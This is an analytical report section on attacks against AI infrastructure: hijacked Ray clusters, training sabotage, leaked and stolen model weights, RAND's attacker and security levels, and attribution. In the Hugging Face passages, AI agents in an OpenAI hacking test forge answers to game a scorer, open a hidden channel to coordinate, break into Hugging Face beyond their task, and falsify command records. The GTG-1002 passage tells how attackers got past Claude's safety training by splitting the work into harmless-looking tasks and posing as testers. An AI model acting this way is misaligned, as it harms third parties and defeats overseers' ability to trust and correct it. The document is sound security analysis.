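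Sabotage is also hard to recognise because training runs often fail for other reasons, such as faulty hardware, damaged data or badly chosen settings. An intermittent fault may disappear as soon as somebody tests for it. Goku's engineers reportedly took suspect machines out of the cluster, tested them and found nothing wrong. iFeng points out that ruling out each possible cause means running another experiment and waiting for the result. In the example above, repeating the full ten days to see whether the outcome changed would cost another $720,000.

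The evidence at ByteDance came from altered software and login records, not from the months spent studying the model's behaviour. Regularly comparing the installed software with official copies would cost less than a second training run. An insider might still evade this check by interfering with the comparison or by tampering with the training data instead.

### The five measures

| | ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024 | ShadowRay 2.0, reported November 2025 | ByteDance, 2024 |
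|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hundreds of clusters, by Oligo's count | Unknown; more than 230,000 servers exposed | One research project, according to ByteDance; at least two, according to former colleagues |
| Sensitivity | Database passwords, keys to outside services, models | Similar, plus a 240 GB archive within reach | Training code and unfinished models |
| Time undetected | Nearly seven months | Possibly 14 months | About ten days, two months or four and a half months, depending on the account |
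| Recoverability | Good for machines, poor for copied data | Good for machines once their owners close them to the internet, poor for copied data | Good once the team found the cause; the lost time is gone |
| Measured loss | None published | None published | 8 million yuan claimed; 500,000 yuan awarded, with an appeal pending |

The times for the Ray campaigns run from the earliest sign of an attack to its discovery, so many victims will have had intruders for less time. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, also dates the start of the first campaign to September 2023, but it relies on Oligo's research, so it doesn't independently confirm the date.

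For ShadowRay 2.0 to cost $1 billion in processor time alone, the attackers would have had to hijack about 560 clusters as valuable as the $3 million one and control 60% of each for a full year. Most exposed servers are probably part of much smaller systems.

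## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights or research, because the thief keeps a copy, whereas owners of hijacked Ray clusters could lock the intruders out and get their processors back.

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a current frontier model's weights. The confirmed losses are two leaked models, some internal discussions at OpenAI and a large set of Google's engineering documents.

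### Two leaked models and an internal forum

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first Llama language model. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, says that at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released one of the most capable models of the time.

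Neither leak seems to have required a break-in. The developers had given copies to outsiders, and one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to cause a leak. The damage was probably modest, since both companies also publish model weights by choice. A leak could do far more harm to a developer that sells access to a model and keeps its weights secret.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of the theft from the Times report 15 months later.

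That delay is one reason not to read much into the lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights. RAND says the most capable attackers usually go undetected for years, and many national security experts told it that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. California's SB 53 wouldn't require disclosure of a theft unless it led to death or injury. The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that spies haven't, because criminals would probably try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom, while spies would keep quiet.

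### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, but the theft included no model weights. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

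Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more than 1,000.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said the company had experience with Google's platform and "just need[ed] to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

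In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point but upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

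On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit puts his fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

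The former Google engineer's lawyers argued that the right sentencing range was zero to six months because Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The judge decided that such a sentence would not reflect how serious the theft was. Any lost sales from stolen trade secrets, like those from stolen weights, might take years to appear, and nobody could then prove what had caused them.

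### How distillation differs from theft

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the original model's answers. The competitor doesn't get the original weights and has to pay for its own training, and its model may be much weaker than the original on anything the collected answers didn't cover.

Securing the weights does little to stop distillation, because a distiller only needs to be a customer. Some don't need an account, because they buy logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, and China rejects the accusation. The dispute is about permission rather than the method, since developers routinely distil their own large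 models into smaller ones.

Distillation could become cheaper if outsiders obtained a model's reasoning traces, the steps it writes out before answering. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move such traces between models.

RAND's list of threats includes distillation because the list covers imitating a model as well as stealing it. It has a separate entry for extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a model's answers. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that nobody could say with much confidence how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

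### Five levels of attacker and five of defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, about how somebody might steal a model's weights. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Several appear earlier in this history, including exposed credentials at Hugging Face and malicious code in packages such as LiteLLM. Others include bribery, extortion, hidden listening devices and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

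RAND then sorted attackers into five levels by their resources and matched each with a security level (SL). The budgets below also appear in a later RAND study of research secrets.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | A defence at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops |
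| 3 | Crime syndicate or disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

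The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have every defence from the levels below. It should have four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for states.

Ding was an insider, which puts him at level 3. A company at SL2 could have good passwords, encryption and guards and still be vulnerable to someone like him, because SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

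Stealing a model can be far cheaper than training one. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. A level 3 operation would cost at most 0.5% of that, and a level 4 operation at most 5%, so an attacker could afford many attempts even though some would fail. States can also save money by reusing tools they developed for other targets.

The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much less about the top ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a level 5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

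### Why know-how is harder to protect than a file

A developer can keep a weights file on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It identifies 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new, including questioning employees in casual conversation, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

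A training method may be stored as code on several laptops, described in internal documentation and on a slide shown to executives, and remembered by everyone who worked on it. A thief needs only one of these sources. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short, and the team gives the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea behind the transformer design on which modern language models are based. Experts at the team's workshop said an idea like that could leak through a conversation at a party.

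Such ideas can save a competitor a lot of money. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A thief who learned a year's worth of these improvements could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing.

The savings are easy to exaggerate, though. The team cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones in 2025 after a final training run that reportedly used $5.6 million of computing. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

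A thief can use stolen weights as soon as they have enough hardware to run them. To use a stolen method, they also need the processors, data and engineers to apply it, though without these they could still sell it to someone better equipped. For a well-resourced competitor, a method may be worth more than any one model because it can improve every model the competitor trains afterwards. But some methods lose their value within weeks, once other laboratories discover them independently.

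The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of the research they need. At level 3 a company would formally classify its documents and watch for unusual behaviour by staff. At level 4 it would restrict travel and remote work, and at level 5 it might house researchers on site and bar them from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. That would slow research, since new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Company AI assistants could also undermine compartmentalisation if they can read all the code and reveal parts of it to staff who aren't allowed to see them.

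Much of the evidence comes from a workshop of 20 experts in May 2025, more than a year before the study appeared. Most participants with a background in intelligence thought measures such as soundproof rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted they were worth the cost. The two groups may have been thinking of different attackers.

### What the laboratories claim, and what outsiders can check

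Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models with some other dangerous abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework instead set its own security requirements for models with "High" capability.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3, a standard from its own scale, to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders. It is close to RAND's SL3 against outsiders but weaker against employees, whom SL3 is also meant to stop.

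By July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already have many of the measures for the first two levels of protection for know-how. They wrote that companies could probably start on the third right away, and that the fourth and fifth might require government help and years of preparation. This is a general assessment, not an inspection of any company.

Outsiders have little information about how many of a company's employees can read its model weights, or whether an alarm would go off if one of them copied the file. After the July attack on Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had six days to examine limited records at OpenAI. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own internal networks more than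 once. The researchers did not evaluate those attacks because the records covered a different period.

Those attacks matter for the security of weights because they happened inside a company that holds some of the most valuable ones. CBS News does not report that the agents copied any, but the only account of how close they came is OpenAI's.

### Moving a terabyte

The size of a frontier model helps protect it from theft because the weights take a long time to send over a slow connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could send it out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

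A limit on outgoing traffic therefore gives the owner time to notice a theft, but it helps only if the owner is watching. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had about two and a half days inside. At 1 megabit a second, they could have copied less than 3% of such a model, which would almost certainly be useless on its own. But the first attackers of Ray clusters went unnoticed for nearly seven months, long enough to make two full copies at that rate.

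The thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte, which would cut the 93 days to 46 but usually makes a model slightly worse.

Some experts RAND consulted called such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others said they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Which view is right depends partly on where the limit applies.

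Suppose that each chatbot user receives 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 4 bytes each. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits a second. If the owner limited the whole service's outgoing data to that rate, a thief who could use all of it would copy a one-terabyte model in about 83 minutes. If the owner instead limited each group of machines serving 1,000 users to the 1.6 megabits a second it needs, copying the model through one group would take about 58 days. A thief who controlled 100 groups could send a different part of the file from each and finish in about 14 hours.

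An intruder with administrator rights might switch off a limit on outgoing data that exists only in software, so RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) calls for a limit built into the hardware. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and described these controls as preliminary.

A network limit does not stop an insider who can plug a drive into the right machine. One terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes under three hours. RAND recommends banning devices near the weights at SL4 and supervising everyone with access at SL5. A network limit also does not help if a less protected copy of the weights exists elsewhere, such as on a research machine.

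Limiting bandwidth also does almost nothing to protect research secrets. If Ding's 2,000 pages totaled 200 megabytes, they would have taken 27 minutes to send over a 1 megabit-per-second connection.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

A developer can't undo the theft of model weights the way a host can restore service after an outage or cancel stolen keys. The developer can't switch off a copy that runs on the thief's machines or fix its flaws.

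The thief can also make more copies. Once Llama was on a file-sharing network, Meta could ask websites to remove links, but people who had already downloaded the file still had it. A court can punish a thief in its jurisdiction and order him to delete what he took, but it can't find copies he has given to other people or make him forget a design.

A stolen model loses commercial value as its developer and competitors release better ones. Its capacity for harm may last longer, because a model that could help somebody commit a serious crime when it was new can still do so after better models exist, unless defences against that crime have improved.

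### The five measures

| | OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Google's documents, 2022 to 2023 | Llama and Mistral leaks, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One company | One company | Two models, open to anyone who found the files |
| Sensitivity | Discussions of OpenAI's technology | Designs for AI chips, networks and supercomputers | Working model weights |
| Time undetected | Not published | Apparently at least 18 months | Little or none after the files appeared publicly |
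| Recoverability | None for what the hacker copied | None for anything Ding passed on | None |
| Measured loss | None published | Over $189,000 in restitution; the defence claimed no actual loss | None published |

The 18 months run from Ding's first upload in May 2022 to December 2023, when he still had access to his own account and made a download from it.

None of the known losses comes near the $1 billion threshold. Training cost, the easiest figure to quote, would be a poor estimate of the damage from a stolen frontier model, because the harm to other people could be much larger and would depend on what the thief did with the copy. For Gemini Ultra, the training cost was about a fifth of the threshold.

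## Who carried out the attacks: criminals, states, insiders and AI agents

What a thief does with a stolen key or copied model depends on who the thief is. In many known cases, the public knows the attacker only by a label, such as "financially motivated group", and the evidence for these labels varies a lot. One party may also choose the target while another does the technical work and a third profits.

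### TeamPCP and the unidentified LiteLLM attacker

Help Net Security reported that researchers linked the March attack on LiteLLM to the criminal group TeamPCP within a day because it closely resembled the attack on Trivy. On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom the FBI calls alleged members of the group. They face 14 charges between them, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The charges are unproven, so the case against the group is stronger than the case against either man.

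"Group" may be too strong a word for TeamPCP. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) quotes Austin Larsen, a Google threat analyst, who describes a community of skilled individuals around one central figure. In May, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack using a worm called Shai-Hulud, whose code had just appeared online. It scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they compromised. The security firm Dataminr said TeamPCP also planned to buy any useful access that entrants obtained. Under that arrangement, outsiders would choose the packages and carry out the attacks, and TeamPCP would profit from the results.

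The contest also makes later attacks harder to attribute. Krebs on Security attributes Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP's members, but Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Help Net Security that nothing connects them to the original 2025 worm, which they cloned. Now that the code is public, finding it in an attack is weak evidence of who launched it. This applies to the worm in Tensorlake's package, which Mishcon de Reya also called Shai-Hulud.

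TeamPCP probably did not set out to attack AI companies. Krebs on Security describes the LiteLLM attack as aimed at AI infrastructure, but Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target it. Trend Micro's reading fits the order of events better, since the attackers first took over a widely used scanner and then got LiteLLM's credentials because LiteLLM happened to run it. Money seems to have been the main aim throughout. In 2024 the group was breaking into Ray control pages and other exposed systems to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026).

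Australian police estimate that the whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and that cleaning up will cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost figure is the largest estimate of actual losses for any of the AI infrastructure cases, but it also covers attacks on GitHub, Red Hat and others. The count of organisations is a minimum, but it is well below the 2,488 corporate domains in the archive from LiteLLM alone, which is another reason not to count every domain as a victim.

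Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, although LiteLLM had finished investigating the attacker's actions by 23 October, according to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attacker used a third engineer's account only to delete records of the release process, Help Net Security reported. The best clue to the motive is that the attacker tested stolen AWS logins for access to AI models, which Martin (2026) also reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. This fits LLMjacking, so the attacker was most likely a criminal after money, though the evidence is weak.

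### Fireworks and North Korea's package attacks

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Greig reports that investigators blamed the early October breach on a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which Fireworks hasn't named. A professional investigation deserves some weight, but outsiders can't compare the breach with the group's other crimes without knowing which group it was. Google's researchers attribute LLMjacking in general to a diverse set of criminal groups in several regions, so the motive alone doesn't narrow down the suspects much.

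States also attack software packages for money. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has linked four compromises on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages, to one North Korean group, which other researchers call Sapphire Sleet. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, AWS bases this link on reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. AWS has "medium confidence" in the link, which usually means the evidence is credible but other explanations remain possible.

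The first of the four, in March 2025, had few downloads and was probably a test. In the other three, the group gained access by tricking a trusted maintainer. One of those packages, axios, has more than 100 million weekly downloads, over four times as many as LiteLLM.

These packages are general web software, used by AI companies and many others. Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, is more specific to AI. In June 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of more than 140 of its packages, and Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a state hacking group. Microsoft says the group mainly targets the financial sector, and AWS also thinks its package attacks are financially motivated. These state hackers therefore had much the same aim as a criminal gang.

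### Insiders

Cases against insiders are often the easiest to prove because employers know who had access and keep records of it. Only Linwei Ding's theft convictions survived, so it is well established that he took Google's documents, but not that he intended to benefit a foreign government. Tian Keyu disputes the extent of his interference at ByteDance but not that it happened.

Insiders are easier to identify, so they probably make up a larger share of solved cases than of all cases. Solved cases will therefore tend to include disgruntled employees, whom RAND ranks well below the leading state groups, and leave out the most capable spies.

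### The agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its hacking test before the July attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them worked out how to exchange messages through a system for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Each agent was a separate run of a model, and many used the same one, so they were less varied than 700 human hackers would have been.

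OpenAI said in July that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues investigated and found a different main motive. The agents had worked out how to forge the answers within hours of setting up their message board, and many could pass only by forging them, because their tasks were accidentally impossible. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up that check.

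No person chose the target. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, and others took up the idea. A few agents acted as coordinators, and the busiest sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

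This attribution is about as firm as any, because OpenAI's admission was against its own interest and Hugging Face's records support it. The agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although the investigators say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

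| Case | Who chose the target | Who did the technical work | Who gained | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | TeamPCP, probably because LiteLLM ran Trivy | TeamPCP | TeamPCP and its ransomware partner | High for the group; unproven for the two men |
| LiteLLM, October | Unknown | Unknown | Probably someone seeking free or resalable access to AI models | Low |
| Fireworks, early October | An unnamed criminal group | Probably the same group | Probably sellers of access to AI models | Moderate |
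| npm packages, 2025 to 2026 | A North Korean group | The same group | Presumably North Korea | Medium for four attacks; high for Mastra |
| Google documents | Ding | Ding | Potentially Ding's own company | Very high for the theft; espionage unproven |
| ByteDance training | Tian | Tian | Nobody, as far as is known | High that he interfered; extent disputed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | AI agents | Nobody | High |

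### Whether people are behind most attacks

A person intended the attack in nearly all the known cases, and the July intrusion is the clear exception. Outsiders might have trouble recognising another such case. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not that nobody was directing the system. If OpenAI had not found and admitted its role, most people would reasonably have blamed criminals.

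The claim is weaker if it means that a person carried out the attack. A person wrote or adapted the LiteLLM malware, but the malware searched thousands of machines without anyone operating it. Criminals had automated much of their work before AI agents could do any of it.

A person's mistake also let in almost every attacker, though this version of the claim is almost impossible to disprove because nearly every flaw in software is somebody's mistake. Examples include a key that LiteLLM had not cancelled, Ray clusters left open to the internet and credentials that Hugging Face users published. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running its test, and the company learned of the breach a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

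People often support the claim with a figure from the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 62% of them involved a "human element". The term refers to people on the victim's side. In the 2025 edition, it included misuse of credentials, tricks such as phishing, errors, and staff interacting with malware, according to DomainTools.

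Verizon's 62% figure for breaches with a human element doesn't measure how many attackers were human, and the other 38% is not the share carried out by machines. Verizon would probably count a human element if an AI agent logged in with a leaked password and no person directed it, but it wouldn't count one if a human spy broke in through a software flaw without fooling anyone.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, sorts attackers by motive. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the threat clusters Mandiant observed, down from 55% in 2024, while espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16%. A threat cluster is a set of activity that analysts think belongs together. One cluster can include a single attack or hundreds, so these percentages are not shares of attacks. The remaining 43% of clusters could include many attackers whose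 motives Mandiant couldn't establish.

Attacks on AI infrastructure also seem to start with stolen or leaked credentials more often than the breaches in either report. Exploited flaws started 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 13% for misused credentials. Mandiant's figures are 32% for flaws and 9% for stolen credentials, according to SecurityWeek. In the AI cases, stolen or leaked credentials led to both LiteLLM attacks, the first Fireworks breach and the malicious Cursor extension. The sample is small and uneven, but the pattern makes sense for companies whose business involves holding other people's keys.

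These base rates may already be out of date, because Verizon's (2026) data comes from 2025, before the latest frontier models. According to Abnormal AI (2026), Verizon found that attackers were using AI to scale up known methods rather than to invent new ones.

### GTG-1002 and attacks that people share with AI

In some operations, people make the main decisions and AI does most of the work, which places them between a human hacker with an AI assistant and an agent acting alone. Anthropic described one in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

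Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The AI scouted networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of what to take. They got round Claude's safety training by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

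Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for giving no technical traces, such as addresses or malware samples, that would let other defenders check it. Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests a second. Critics noted that the company sells AI to defenders and benefits if AI looks powerful. However, Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so people still had to check its results.

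The percentage is hard to interpret in any case. If AI sends 900 of an operation's 1,000 commands, it has done 90% of the work by that count, but the people who chose the target and decided what to steal are still responsible for the attack. The figure is a better guide to how much labour the attackers saved. A group that needs people for only a tenth of the work could, in principle, attack about ten times as many targets with the same staff, if checking the AI's mistakes doesn't use up the time saved.

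### How far AI can carry an attack alone

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported a test of whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack a simulated company network without human help. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

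The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Later models have probably done better on the same test, but a higher score would not show whether they could succeed against such a company either.

The July intrusion provides some of the missing evidence, because Hugging Face was a working company with security tools and the agents still gained high-level access within about half a day. But hundreds of agents took part, whereas AISI's result was for one model working alone. Hugging Face's staff were also slow to act on their alerts. The incident shows that many agents together can get deep into a real network when the defenders react slowly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a single agent could do against a team that responds within minutes.

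### People's patience and agents' numbers

Human attackers are arguably more dangerous than AI agents. They know what a stolen item is worth and who will buy it, while the agents at Hugging Face took a signing key and did little with it beyond downloading a file. People can also take their time. Half of the espionage and North Korean IT worker cases that Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for more than 122 days, compared with a median of 14 days for all cases. A thief could use those months to find a company's best model and copy it slowly enough to avoid attention.

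Agents have an advantage in numbers. The agents on OpenAI's message board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, hundreds were soon using it. Some ran experiments that would help others but were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, a sacrifice that a criminal gang would have trouble persuading its members to make.

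AI agents can also make an attack harder to investigate. Agents developed a way to make the record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained small tests of this method. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free AI credits in six days, mostly because there was so much to read, and few victims could afford that.

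AI agents can work quickly, but so can simpler automation. Criminals who break into networks often hand the access to other groups, and the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, SecurityWeek reported. Mandiant thinks many of the shortest times came from automated handoffs, which don't need an advanced AI model.

Present evidence suggests that people are still a greater threat than AI agents. People were behind all the known thefts for profit or espionage, and the one large attack that agents started by themselves did little lasting damage. But people can also use agents in their attacks, as GTG-1002 did on a small scale. An attacker intent on espionage who had several hundred reliable AI agents would be more dangerous than people or agents acting alone.

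### What limited the damage

The attackers' own goals helped limit past damage. TeamPCP had code that could wipe machines but set it to run only on targets in Iran. The second group of Ray attackers left their victims enough capacity to keep working. Attackers who mine cryptocurrency need their victims' machines to keep running, and those who sell stolen access to AI models need their victims' accounts to stay open.

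In other cases defences limited the harm, as when PyPI quickly removed the malicious LiteLLM releases. Luck also helped in that March incident, because a bug in the malware led to its discovery.

The agents' narrow aim and the defenders' response both limited the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack was also fading before the defenders ended it. Activity had fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut the agents off, because many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs stopped at once. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

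An attacker's motive may limit the damage they do, but that limit can disappear if they pass their access to someone else. TeamPCP may have wanted only to sell the credentials it stole, but Kenneth Hartman of the security training organisation SANS told Help Net Security that they had already led to at least one confirmed attack by the group's ransomware partner, Vect.

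## Losses compared with the worst cyber incidents in other critical systems

No published loss from an attack on AI infrastructure comes near $1 billion. The highest estimate is from Australian police, who expect the whole TeamPCP campaign to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including losses to victims outside AI. Single incidents in other critical systems have cost billions of dollars.

### Five incidents outside AI

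The attackers behind NotPetya hid destructive software in a 2017 update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software spread through company networks in at least 65 countries and left the computers it reached unusable. The shipping company Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. *Rewriting History* (2026), Tom Johansmeyer's study of 24 large cyber events, uses that figure. Johansmeyer rejects a RAND range of $3 billion to $57 billion because both ends are too far from the other estimates.

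In 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until staff switched it back on by hand. The financial loss is not known. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares several blackouts and concludes that those caused by cyberattacks have so far been less severe and easier to fix than people feared.

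**Change Healthcare, 2024.** Change Healthcare passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. A ransomware group got in with stolen credentials, and the company's owner, UnitedHealth, took Change Healthcare's systems offline. For weeks, many hospitals and doctors could not get paid. The attackers also stole data on about 190 million people. Johansmeyer's figure of $1.6 billion is the high end of a forecast made in April 2024, two months after the attack. UnitedHealth later put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for 2024. Neither figure includes the hospitals' losses.

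**CrowdStrike, 2024.** The security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time, which took days. Two firms that model cyber losses have estimated the cost. Parametrix puts it at $5.4 billion, and Cyence at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion.

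Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower figure, partly because $5.4 billion would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in 2017. That reason is weak, because he then uses the lower figure to argue that recent events are smaller than older ones. Insurers also told him that the total loss was not far above the insured loss, which is a better reason, though outsiders can't check it.

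**Jaguar Land Rover, 2025.** An attack linked to the hacking group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters shut the carmaker's assembly lines, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Centre rated the attack Category 3 based on an estimated loss of £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). The Centre launched in 2025, after the other four incidents.

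### The Binance theft

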